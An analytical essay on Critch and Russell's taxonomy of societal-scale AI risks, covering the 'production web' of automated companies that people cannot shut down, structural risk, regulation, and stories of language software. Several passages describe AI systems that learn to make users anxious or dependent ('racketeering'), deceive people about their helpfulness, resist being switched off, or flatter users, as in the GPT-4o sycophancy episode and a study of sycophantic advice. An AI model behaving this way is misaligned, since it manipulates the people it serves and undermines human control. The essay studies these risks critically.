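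These cuts remove detail from a part of the story that the paper relies on. Critch and Russell conclude that preventing such scenarios depends on regulatory foresight and coordination. They suggest that companies could file auditable reports on their use of computing, as they already do for their finances. But regulators in version 1c also demand detailed reports, and the regulators fail because countries undercut one another. Critch and Russell do write that audits of single companies will not be enough and that some institution must eventually monitor how computing systems interact worldwide. Still, someone who knows only Story 1b, which has a single sentence on failed audits, might reasonably think that better record-keeping would have prevented the catastrophe.

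### One version instead of four

After the story, Critch and Russell summarise it in four abstract steps:

1. AI spread during a period when it was helping its users.
2. People gradually handed control to AI systems under competitive pressure. Institutions had to (a) work faster by automating internally and (b) close deals faster by preferring to deal with other fully automated companies.
3. People could not agree on when, or how much, to slow down or stop the advance of the technology.
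4. Once competition had produced a closed web, its companies had no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being, and they eventually became harmful.

The summary doesn't depend on managers, engineers or banks, so it fits versions 1a, 1b and 1c of 2021 about as well as it fits Story 1b. Its four steps express much of what those three versions had in common, in far less space. The summary fits version 1d less well, because the DAOs there intimidate heads of state, which is not much like a gradual handover under competitive pressure.

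Critch made a stronger claim in the 2021 versions than he and Russell did in 2023. He kept the ending fixed while changing who did what, which suggested that if someone blocks one route, competition will open another. A single story can show at most that the outcome is possible. Critch and Russell call the second half of Story 1b "just one way it could play out", but they don't describe any others.

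As a result, Story 1b in the 2023 paper is easier to answer with a simple fix, such as a ban on software that manages people or stricter reporting. The earlier version 1b was a reply to the first proposal, because engineering was automated first and the web formed anyway. Version 1c was a reply to the second. Neither reply was conclusive, but a newcomer who reads only the 2023 paper doesn't see them.

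The retelling also loses something by dropping the RAAP vocabulary. Competitive pressure remains in the second step, but Critch and Russell no longer describe it as a control loop. They keep part of the practical conclusion by calling for new norms to steer many agents collectively away from a harmful pattern.

The weaker claim may be enough for their purpose, since a class in a taxonomy needs an example but not proof that the example is hard to avoid. Space was probably also a factor, because the paper has seven stories and four nearly identical ones would have crowded out the rest. In the highlights of his announcement, Critch put the diagram before the story, as "Industries that could eventually get out of control in a closed loop", and then linked to the production web as an instance. By then he may have wanted readers to remember the loop more than the story.

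Critch and Russell still use some variation. They present Story 3b, about software that mediates between governments, as a variant of Story 3a, about software that helps people write emails. In both, the software learns to increase its own use, and it damages personal trust in 3a and international relations in 3b. This shows that one mechanism can do several kinds of harm, but it cannot show that a particular harm is hard to avoid, which was the purpose of the 2021 versions.

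### The new ending

All four production-web versions of 2021 end in extinction. In Story 1b, humanity still has to decide near the end whether to shut down the web, which Critch and Russell call "a difficult collective action problem". They don't explain the difficulty, but presumably whoever shuts down their part of the web first will go hungry first, while everyone else waits. Story 1b thus adds a failure among the people who would have to agree on a shutdown to the 2021 failure, which was mostly one of competition among companies and countries.

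The wider range of outcomes suits a taxonomy of societal-scale harm, since famine and war also count as harm on that scale. It may also seem more believable to people new to the subject, who can accept that dismantling an automated economy might be ruinous without accepting that the economy would kill everyone. That could be why Critch and Russell changed it. But Bengio and Ng had asked for concrete accounts of harm that included extinction, and Story 1b offers less of this than version 1a did, because extinction is now half of the worst case and takes up only part of one sentence.

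The new paragraph does not quite fit what comes before it. Just before it, people "are unable to stop them from operating", in a sentence almost unchanged from 2021. In the new paragraph, they have to decide when to stop the companies, and in the best case they succeed. The two passages can be reconciled if people are unable to stop the web without consequences they would refuse to accept. Version 1c was clearer on this point because its governments left the web running to avoid a civil war.

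In version 1c, governments would have had to fight a war against both the companies and the people who depended on them to survive. In Story 1b that war becomes a possible ending, but Critch and Russell describe it as conflict "between humanity and the fully automated companies", as though all humans would be on one side. The older version is easier to believe, since people who get their food from the production web would have good reason to defend it.

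The new ending also connects slow and fast disasters, which Critch had mostly kept apart. In 2021, the slow versions of the production web stayed gradual to the end, and sudden wars had separate stories. Story 1b is gradual for most of its length, then the damage becomes rapid and may lead to fighting. A long period of dependence could decide how a short crisis turns out, because by then people would have lost many of the companies, skills and supplies needed to manage without the web. This goes a little beyond the text, since Critch and Russell do not say how quickly a conflict would start or how long it would last.

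Critch and Russell also do not explain how the companies could fight. In version 1d, the DAOs fortified their territory against one another. Story 1b has no such preparations, and the companies' facilities, which were "well-defended" in 2021, are now only "secure", which could mean little more than having good locks. Military conflict would require a further step, such as companies automating the arms industry or governments hiring them for defence, and the story includes neither.

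The timing of the failure to agree is also unclear. In the four-step summary it comes before the point about the closed web, but in the story nobody tries to slow automation until the web is already running. The difference matters because an early agreement might slow economic growth somewhat, while a late one could mean famine. Critch and Russell seem to want people to act early. They propose that one or more institutions oversee the world's algorithms and assess whether humanity could still shut down or redirect the economy that runs on them. On the story's timetable, such an institution would have to warn people while living standards were still rising, when few would want to hear it.

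## What does the taxonomy generalise?

In 2021 Critch explained the production web in two ways. Many agents had each played a part without any of them being mainly responsible, and competition had gradually pushed people out. Critch and Russell built Type 1 of their taxonomy, "diffusion of responsibility", on the first explanation. It covers harms caused by technology for which no single institution is primarily responsible. The other five types assume a unified creator. In Type 2 the creator did not expect the technology to affect society much, and in Type 3 the creator expected a large effect but thought it would be good. Type 4 covers creators who knowingly let harm happen in pursuit of something else, such as profit. Types 5 and 6 cover deliberate use as a weapon, by criminals and by states.

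The definition of Type 1 does not mention competition, which drives Story 1b but elsewhere comes up mostly in passing, as when Critch and Russell compare Type 1 to a "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it. Type 1 therefore covers far more than the production web, including a market crash that lasts a few minutes and a kind of discrimination nobody planned. The drawback is that a reader cannot tell from the Type 1 label alone what keeps a harm going.

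### Two tiers in 2020, one in 2023

ARCHES, the 2020 report by Critch and Krueger, allowed for both explanations because it divided risks into two tiers. Its decision tree about the developers covered only "Tier 1", the events in which someone deploys a technology that humanity cannot survive. "Tier 2" covered the social conditions that make such events more likely: unsafe races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, people growing weaker through reliance on machines, and poor public discussion of the danger. A race could raise the odds of every kind of Tier 1 event, including those for which no single team was responsible. The self-sustaining machine economy appeared in Tier 1 as an event with no responsible team and in Tier 2 as a condition that develops over time.

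Critch and Russell kept a version of the first tier and dropped the second. They do not say why, but Critch and Krueger had described their second tier as non-exhaustive, and by 2023 Critch wanted to promote exhaustive arguments. A responsible group either exists or doesn't, so a tree that begins with that question covers every case. Nobody could show that a list of social causes is complete. Critch and Russell call Type 1 "a hedge" in case the other five types leave something out. Defining Type 1 by the absence of a responsible group suits that purpose, but it doesn't identify a cause, which has to come from each story separately.

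### Story 1a, step by step

Story 1a, "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", shows what Critch and Russell gained by generalising. Scientists develop an algorithm that answers questions about a person from information anyone can find or buy, such as social media posts, CVs, browsing histories and shopping records. It becomes freely available, and employers start using it to predict whether an applicant will be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who share characteristics with past offenders have trouble finding work, and some of those left unemployed steal to meet basic needs. Critch and Russell support this last step by citing economic research on how unemployment affects crime.

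The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. Unemployment predicts property crime, so the algorithm leads them to suspect and arrest more unemployed people. Some of those arrests are mentioned on social media, which the algorithm uses as a source, so it then rates the same people as likely to be arrested again. This gives employers even more reason to turn them down.

The cycle in this story continues because the predictions help bring about the arrests that confirm them, and it doesn't require anyone to compete. The algorithm could be quite accurate throughout, so an employer who checked its record would probably keep trusting it. If one employer stopped using it, some applicants would benefit, but the cycle would continue.

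Critch wrote in 2021 that a robust process probably has a control loop behind it. Story 1a has one, but it isn't competitive pressure, so the story needs a different remedy from the production web. A ban on arrest predictions in hiring might well break the cycle in 1a even if companies competed as hard as before, but a rule that narrow would do very little about a production web. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists "accountability diffusion" and the compounding of unfairness and bias as separate ethical implications of systems with many agents. In Story 1a, the compounding causes the harm, and the diffusion makes it harder to find anyone who will stop it.

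Story 1a may not belong in Type 1. The first question in the tree is whether a unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology, and one group of scientists seems to have created the algorithm. If the scientists count as such a group, the story moves to Type 2, harms that are "bigger than expected", whose examples include "an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype". Critch and Russell remark under Type 2 that both Type 1 stories show a technology spreading beyond what its creators probably intended.

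Elsewhere, Critch and Russell use a looser wording that covers responsibility for a technology's creation or use. The story fits Type 1 better under that wording, because employers and police used the algorithm without any joint plan. The choice of wording affects what should be done. If the scientists are accountable, they should be more careful about what they release, but if no one is, somebody has to look at hiring and policing together, which is not normally one person's job.

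### From some people to all people

After Story 1a, Critch and Russell claim that all of humanity could become "similarly disempowered". Some features of the story carry over to the production web: nobody intends the result, each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and people have no easy legal way to object.

The mechanism does not carry over to all of humanity, because the people in Story 1a lose power relative to other people. When an employer rejects one applicant, someone else presumably gets the job, and a score that marked everybody as a future criminal would be useless for hiring. The employers and the police also stay in charge. They can put up with the cycle because it mostly harms others, and they could end it if it began to harm them. All of humanity would lose power only if the people who could stop the process lost power too, and nothing in Story 1a would cause that.

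Critch and Russell recognise the gap. They follow their claim with the question "How?" and answer it with the production web, so Story 1a works better as an introduction to the idea than as a premise in an argument for it. One way to fill the gap, which they do not try, is to argue that people could be excluded group by group. In Story 1b, managers automate their own jobs, other workers follow, and eventually even board members cannot tell what their companies are doing. At each stage, those still in charge might gain from the previous exclusion, as the employers in Story 1a think they do. That argument would still have to explain why the last groups, such as owners and governments with armies, would let themselves be excluded.

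The comparisons with algal blooms, rebellious colonies, the oil and tobacco industries, and ants that can eat only from acacia trees come between the two stories. Each supports a different part of the claim, such as independence from people or resistance to control. A production web would need more or less all the parts at once, and none of the comparisons comes close to that, so they make the individual parts of the story more believable than the whole.

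These examples also end more mildly than Story 1b might. Swimmers can escape toxic algae, and countries generally survive the loss of a colony. The ants go on living because the tree benefits from their protection. A production web would get no such benefit from people, which is a large part of why it is dangerous. The ants are therefore decent evidence that humanity could become unable to live without AI, but not that AI would then let humanity die.

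Critch and Russell mention the tobacco industry only briefly, but the example is more hopeful than they let on. They write that the industry was hard to regulate "for many years", which suggests that governments later had more success. They would presumably reply that an AI industry could behave the same way but much faster, so a correction as slow as the one for tobacco, which took decades, might come too late. This is reasonable if AI systems do think and act much faster than people.

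Oil and tobacco are odd examples for Type 1. The companies that sell cigarettes are well known, and companies that knowingly do harm for profit belong in Type 4, wilful indifference. These industries show that people can know exactly whom to blame and still fail to stop them. This supports Critch's emphasis in 2021 on the process, but does little to support a class based on the absence of anyone to blame.

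### Structural risk

Both texts cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an article published on the law and security website Lawfare. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that most analysts divided AI risks into accidents and misuse, and so looked only at the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a "structural" perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives, and how those incentives affect what people do with the technology. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

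One of Critch and Russell's examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed the car's vision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Improving the engineers' skills might have helped, but it would not have removed the pressure.

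This case has both a structural cause and a company that can be held responsible. Critch and Russell don't consider that combination when they cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the claim that automated processes can do harm when no one in particular is primarily responsible. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do discuss bad outcomes that nobody wanted, but their test is whether the risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. Critch's use of the concept in 2021 was closer to theirs, when he described the distrust between two countries in his flash-war stories. He objected then that Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave little attention to control loops, but the 2023 definition of Type 1 leaves control loops out entirely.

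*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is a perspective, not a category. Any accident or misuse can have structural causes, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a footnote, the post describes the avalanche idea as essentially the same as Critch's robust agent-agnostic process. If that is right, Critch and Russell gave one branch of their tree to something that can apply to every kind of harm. Their tree would put a company that cuts corners because its rivals do on a different branch, although the pressure behind it is much the same.

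Forum users argued about whether calling a risk "structural" understates people's blame for it. Commenting on David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounded more as though no person or organisation was at fault. Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, thought this was a good point but still found "structural" the better description in many cases. He worried that people would otherwise conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

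Two years later, in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. To count as structural, a harm must be one that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. This definition resembles the 2019 test of Allan Dafoe, who is a co-author. Shah and colleagues name incentives and culture as the main drivers of structural risks, and they classify most failures of multi/multi alignment as structural. They leave these risks out of their plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily supply.

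Deciding who is responsible can change incentives as well as assign blame, because a company that has to pay for the harm it does has a reason to prevent it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, supports this. The actors whom the experts held most responsible face competitive pressure against precaution, and they have "structural reasons not to act" while others bear the cost. Regulation, liability or compulsory insurance could in principle make them bear that cost. But liability requires someone to sue, and a Type 1 harm by definition has no primary culprit.

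### Multi/multi delegation in an unexpected place

The 2023 paper does give a more general account of why a harmful pattern might persist, but under Type 3, which covers well-meant technology that turns out "worse than expected". Critch and Russell warn that under multi/multi delegation, where many people rely on many AI systems, AI systems or teams of people and AI could end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game theory problem, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Because neither has a reason to change course alone, a harmful pattern could persist even if no one is malicious, and the explanation doesn't mention blame.

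The idea seems out of place under Type 3, since a harm reaches Type 3 only if it has a unified creator. Critch and Russell were probably working up from one user with one system to many of each, so multi/multi came last. In one short paragraph, they say that people will eventually need a mathematical framework in which many AI systems can serve many people at once, and that it would help with the other problems in the paper. They don't begin to construct one. If they had put this paragraph under Type 1, that class would have had at least one candidate mechanism.

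### A crash with a trigger

Critch and Russell's one real example of Type 1 is the flash crash of 2010, which took over a trillion dollars off the value of US stocks within minutes. According to a summary quoted by Mother Jones (2010), the official inquiry traced the plunge to a single firm's attempt to hedge, or protect itself against losses, and not to market manipulation. In the last minutes before 2:45 pm, as prices fell rapidly, the firm's program sold about 35,000 futures contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, out of the 75,000 it was meant to sell.

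The crash probably still belongs in Type 1. One firm's sale triggered it, but a sale of that size would not normally cost other people a trillion dollars, and the result depended on how everyone else's programs and traders responded. Saying that "no one is primarily responsible" is still a judgement about how much weight to give the firm's sale, and reasonable people could give it more.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices stabilised when it resumed. In June the SEC, the US securities regulator, approved rules for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading in it for the next five, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. The rule applied regardless of who caused the movement. According to the CFTC's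 *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), SEC and CFTC staff released preliminary findings on 18 May and a further report on 30 September, so the SEC acted on the interaction months before the official inquiry was complete.

### The three Type 1 problems

Critch and Russell finish their discussion of Type 1 with three problems that somebody will have to solve:

| Problem | What they call for | Where they suggest starting |
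|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | Rules for algorithms, and for how they interact with people, like the rules for food and drugs | A standard language for describing algorithms, and reports on computing use |
| Oversight | One or more institutions that watch how algorithms behave worldwide | A global report on computing and communications |
| Technical | A new discipline that studies the social and technical setting of algorithms | Simplified mathematical models and diagrams |

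Critch and Russell draw an analogy with lead in food. The amount in any one meal may be too small to notice, but over time it damages mental health, and if it harms enough people this way, it harms institutions too. The US Food and Drug Administration protects the public by classifying and testing products and by making shops and pharmacies keep readable records. For algorithms, Critch and Russell suggest something like the Unified Modeling Language, a standard way of drawing how the parts of a computer system work with each other and with users.

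Lead is a good example of harm without a single culprit, but it is easy to regulate because the total harm falls when a regulator limits the lead in each product. The harm in Story 1b comes from trade between companies, and there may be no measurable share of it in any one company. Testers would also miss the problem in Story 1a if they examined the algorithm alone, since its predictions might be correct. They would have to study it while both employers and police were using it. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes the general point that "individually aligned agents can participate in harmful collective dynamics", so a system can pass a test in isolation and still contribute to harm.

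Critch and Russell quote Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, on reporting computing use. In April 2023 he asked the US Senate to let the government require companies to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to require reports on the largest training runs and clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

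Such thresholds would show who has the largest systems, but not which companies trade with each other or whether people could still interrupt that trade. A production web made of many modest systems might never reach the thresholds. Tracking that trade would be the job of the global overseer, and Critch and Russell leave open whether the overseer should be the whole public, government agencies, an international organisation or a professional standards body. The choice matters because a full record of the world's computing and communications would also be a powerful tool for surveillance.

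### Does anyone watch the interactions now?

The main AI laws mostly address single developers and deployers. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University examined the European Union's AI Act, US guidance for federal agencies and several other frameworks. It found that each company typically manages the risks of its own component, without the coordination needed to reduce harms that come largely from interactions. Under the EU Act, most providers also assess their own systems, but AI in the safety components of products needs an outside evaluation.

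The Act applies the phrase "systemic risk" to individual general-purpose models that are especially capable, and requires each model's provider to assess that risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "systemic" in a sense much closer to Type 1, for risks from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. In the United States, California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. These requirements may well reveal a dangerous model, but they don't make anyone responsible for tracking what happens between companies that use safe ones.

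The Knight essay's first recommendation is that policymakers map the technical and organisational parts of a system that relate to a particular harm. This is close to what Critch and Russell wanted from their new discipline, though on a smaller scale. A map of Story 1a would show the employers, the police and social media together, so that a reader could see the cycle, but it would still need an owner with the power to act on it.

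Finance comes closest to having one. Besides the trading halts, the United States has had a Financial Stability Oversight Council since 2010, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, including those from connections between large firms. The council shows that a government can create a body to watch interactions, at least in a sector with good records and fairly clear signs of trouble. It would have much less evidence of a production web, because mines, builders and freight companies are mostly outside its remit, and the web's companies would look like unusually sound businesses for years.

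## How does the taxonomy treat language models?

Critch and Russell published their paper between six and seven months after ChatGPT came out, but neither "ChatGPT" nor "large language model" appears in it. They write about "natural language" tools and, in one story, a "chat-bot". Their closest references to the products of the day are a citation of China's draft rules for generative AI services and a footnote about two Microsoft chatbots, Tay and Bing Chat.

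The taxonomy has no separate class for language models because the questions in its decision tree are about the people behind a technology, such as what they expected it to do and whether they meant any harm. A language model can therefore be in the same class as a trading algorithm and in a different class from another copy of itself. Language software still causes the harm in at least five of the paper's seven stories, including Story 1b, which involves management assistants.

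The footnote on Tay shows that the taxonomy is not always easy to apply. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist abuse. Critch and Russell cite it to show how much trouble machine-written hate speech can cause. They then say it might belong in Type 3, since Microsoft released it intentionally and wanted it to talk to all of society, "or perhaps Type 5", criminal weaponization. They add that Bing Chat's safety problems, then only a few months old, could be viewed similarly. They don't explain why they mention Type 5, but presumably they were thinking of the users who set out to corrupt Tay. Strictly, though, the tree classifies harms only by what the creators intended, and Microsoft plainly did not intend this one.

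### Four stories about language software

Story 2a, "Hate Speech Leak", is about a social media company that wants a tool for flagging hate speech. To test the tool, researchers train a text generator to write large amounts of hate speech, and it proves quite inventive. This makes the flagging tool very robust. Then the generated text accidentally leaks onto the internet, and people who want to stir up hatred reuse it as "scientifically proven insults". The generator did what the researchers trained it to do, so a better training signal would not have helped. The company failed to contain the text, which anyone can copy without running the AI system that wrote it.

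In Story 2b, "The Indulging Advice Bot", a chatbot helps people talk about stress in their personal lives. In a six-month trial, users report a large benefit and almost never regret using it. The developers then release a free version that people can download and run offline. More than half of all people aged 20 to 30 become regular users. The bot often tells them to "get some distance from their stressors", and many begin to think about quitting a job or leaving college. The thought would ordinarily pass, but their friends use the same bot and are thinking it too. Whole groups of friends leave together, unemployment rises, and public education suffers.

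The advice in 2b may be sensible for many of the people who get it. It does harm because whole groups of friends receive it, and the developers could not have seen this in their trial because they hadn't recruited such groups. The way they released the software makes things worse. Once people have it on their own computers, the developers can't withdraw it, and they may not even know how many copies are running.

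The two Type 3 stories depend on training signals instead. In Story 3a, "The Cynical Email Helper", a company with over a billion users offers software that drafts email replies and privately explains each draft to the user. In the paper's example, Julia invites the user to a party at 8:00. The helper suggests asking to come at 9:00 and advises the user not to mention an earlier plan with Kevin, because Julia "might be jealous or offended". The helper gets positive feedback whenever a user sends a suggested reply. Users send more of these replies when they feel nervous, so the helper gradually learns to make them nervous. Over the years, a large part of the population becomes anxious about writing to other people, quick to take offence and excessively distrustful.

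Story 3b, "The Corrupt Mediator", moves the same problem to governments, which use a company's software to negotiate laws and treaties. The company trains the software to increase user engagement, which it takes as a sign of good performance. The software learns to settle short-term disputes in ways that please officials, while the agreements between their governments grow more complex. Eventually the governments cannot manage foreign affairs without the software. Trade declines, and wars gradually become more frequent because countries have less reason to cooperate.

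Critch and Russell call this behaviour "racketeering", meaning that a system creates new problems for its users so that they will rely on it more. They list it next to deception, where a system trained on user feedback tricks people into thinking it is more helpful than it is, and self-preservation, where a system uses racketeering or deception to stop people from turning it off. Story 3a suggests a simple remedy. The product's creators wish they had asked users "how are you feeling about your email today?" to learn whether it was helping people, separately from how much people used it.

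### One chatbot in all six types

The tree is easier to understand if the software stays fixed and only the people behind it change. Suppose a chatbot like the one in Story 2b is a little too quick to advise stressed people to quit their jobs. Its parameters, its advice and the resulting rise in unemployment are the same in every row below.

| Who is behind the chatbot | Type |
|---|---|
| Volunteers around the world built it from shared parts, and no group is in charge | 1: diffusion of responsibility |
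| A small team put it online as a research demonstration and expected few users | 2: bigger than expected |
| A large company launched it to improve people's lives and thought it safe | 3: worse than expected |
| The same company learned about the harm but kept going because the product was profitable | 4: wilful indifference |
| A criminal gang built it to push people out of work and recruit them | 5: criminal weaponization |
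| A government built it to weaken a rival's economy | 6: state weaponization |

An engineer could not tell from testing the chatbot which row of the taxonomy it came from. Someone would have to interview its creators or read their emails. The distinction is therefore inconvenient for safety testing, but it helps in deciding what to do next. The small team needs better forecasts of who will use its work, while the large company in the fourth row already knows who will use its work and needs a reason to stop.

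Story 3b and Story 4, the paper's example of wilful indifference, are a pair like this. In both, a company's automated system learns to make users cause problems that only the company's tools can solve, and Critch and Russell point out the resemblance. The main difference is that in Story 4 some employees complain but the company carries on.

Criminals who misuse somebody else's chatbot are harder to place. Critch and Russell want Type 5 to cover them, since one of their examples is a therapy program whose goal somebody has altered so that it causes psychological trauma. But the company that made the program did not intend harm, so a literal reading of the tree would put the case under an earlier type. One could fix this by counting whoever altered the program as a creator, though that works less well for a person who only types a malicious request.

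General-purpose models are also hard to classify. Each of the four stories involves a separate product with a single purpose, but people now use one model for advice, email and negotiation. Its creators may have correct expectations about one use and none about another. The leading AI companies openly expect their models to change society, so hardly anything they release could count as Type 2 unless one classifies individual updates instead of whole products.

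### What Critch and Russell propose

For Type 2, Critch and Russell want AI systems that can predict how large an effect their actions will have and avoid having a larger one than intended. Designers could declare some features of society off limits, such as the unemployment rate for the advice bot. The paper describes two ways to do this. A "model-based" system has an internal representation of the world and uses it to estimate an action's effect before choosing. A "model-free" system has no such representation of the effect. It learns from experience what to avoid, using signals from a trusted outside source that measures the effect, much as people can respect a neighbour's boundaries without hearing the reasons for them.

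Critch and Russell acknowledge that these ideas are preliminary, that researchers had hardly tried them in real settings, and that nobody had applied them to natural language systems. The last limitation is important here because both Type 2 stories are about natural language systems. They also expect that learning what not to influence will be hard for AI systems, since doctors, lawyers and therapists need long training to learn this, along with at least an amateur's knowledge of the world outside their own field.

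An impact limit probably would not have caught the problem in Story 2b. No single conversation has a large effect on unemployment, so a system that checked its answers one at a time would approve all of them. An outside signal such as the monthly unemployment figure would arrive late and mostly reflect other causes.

Critch and Russell's second proposal, "scope sensitivity", is that a system should behave differently, and usually more cautiously, when many copies of it are running. If a bot persuades one person to eat lunch in Central Park, that person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people to go there at once, the park is horribly crowded. Each copy would need a rough estimate of how many others are running, so the copies would have to communicate at least a little, perhaps through human overseers who limit the size of a trial.

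The bot in Story 2b runs offline, so its copies could communicate only if it were released in a different way. Knowing the total number of users would not be enough either. In that story, ten thousand users who have never met are less of a problem than ten thousand who belong to the same groups of friends, and a bot could learn who is friends with whom only by collecting information that many people would rather keep private. Cautious advice can also go wrong at scale, because a bot that told every unhappy worker to stay would be just as uniform as one that told them all to leave.

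The main proposal for the Type 3 stories is the "assistance game", an idea from Russell's research in which a person and an AI system play a game together. The system's objective is to serve the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and has to learn about them by watching what the person does. Deceiving the person would be a poor strategy because it would distort the system's information about its objective. Creating problems for the person, or resisting being switched off at the person's expense, would also be a poor strategy.

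An email helper designed this way would treat a sent message as evidence about what the user wants, and would get no reward for the sending itself. Critch and Russell say the approach helps "to some degree", but warn that designers may specify the game wrongly and that its simplest form does not deal with technology that changes people's preferences. The second limit is serious in Story 3a, because after a few years with the original helper, people might sincerely prefer guarded, anxious emails. A system that learned their preferences accurately would keep writing them.

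The simplest form of the game also has only one person. Critch and Russell write that a realistic game needs at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and some representation of the rest of society. Julia, who receives the emails, would belong to the rest of society. They do not say how to represent her, although the harm in Story 3a is largely to people's trust in one another.

Later, the paper considers language software as a possible remedy for war. Under Type 6, Critch and Russell suggest a research problem in which Alice can see the goal of a video game, Bob holds the controller, and an assistant called Medi offers Alice messages to send him. Alice gets a small penalty for writing her own message and none for using one of Medi's. If this works, the next step would be to give Alice and Bob different goals and let Medi mediate. Medi does almost exactly what the software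 in Stories 3a and 3b does, but it is scored on Bob's success in the game minus Alice's penalties. That score is easy to calculate in a video game, but a treaty has no equivalent, which is presumably why the company in Story 3b used engagement.

### A real training signal goes wrong

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, came quite close to Story 3a. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

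OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the company scores them with a mixture of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that the new signal, together with changes to memory and other features, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's first explanation, quoted in Simon Willison's blog note *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

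The review before the launch resembles the trial in Story 2b. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company launched the new version because of the users' response and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

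This supports fairly well one part of Story 3a, that a company can train a chatbot on users' approval, get behaviour it did not want, and see only good results in its measurements. But the evidence is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part". It also did not report measuring how the flattery affected anyone.

OpenAI completed the launch on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began to restore the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In Story 3a, by contrast, it takes years for everyone to notice. This may be partly because exaggerated flattery is easy to spot and even to joke about, while a slow increase in nervousness is not. Unlike the developers in Story 2b, OpenAI could also replace the model for everyone, because it ran on the company's own servers.

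The update, which involved one model over a few days, sounds more like Type 2 than Type 3. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to have a large impact, which suggests Type 3, but it expected this update to be "fairly subtle" and so did not announce it in advance. It also wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. If OpenAI had left the update in place after that Sunday, Type 4 would have been the natural class.

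### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the other half of the problem, how such a chatbot affects its users. They first gave 11 language models more than 11,000 descriptions of personal situations and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The descriptions included 2,000 online forum posts that the researchers chose because readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

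They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The percentages below compare people who got support with people who got criticism.

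| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict; reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict; participants believe the reply is from a person or from an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

"Repair" means apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed source significantly affected these judgements. Participants who got support rated the replies as better, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions.

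The design probably makes flattery look somewhat more harmful than it is. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second chatbot was harsh, so some of the gap may come from people who felt guiltier than they would have without any advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody outside the real conflicts had assessed who was at fault either, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. In the live-chat experiment, the effect on willingness to repair was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

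Even so, the results support two further parts of Story 3a. Advice from a chatbot can make people less willing to mend a relationship, at least for the moment, yet they like that chatbot better and want to use it again. A company that tracked only ratings and repeat visits would therefore miss the harm. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions linked to chatbots, reports a related finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed a user's delusions. This is only a correlation, and people with strong delusions may simply talk for longer.

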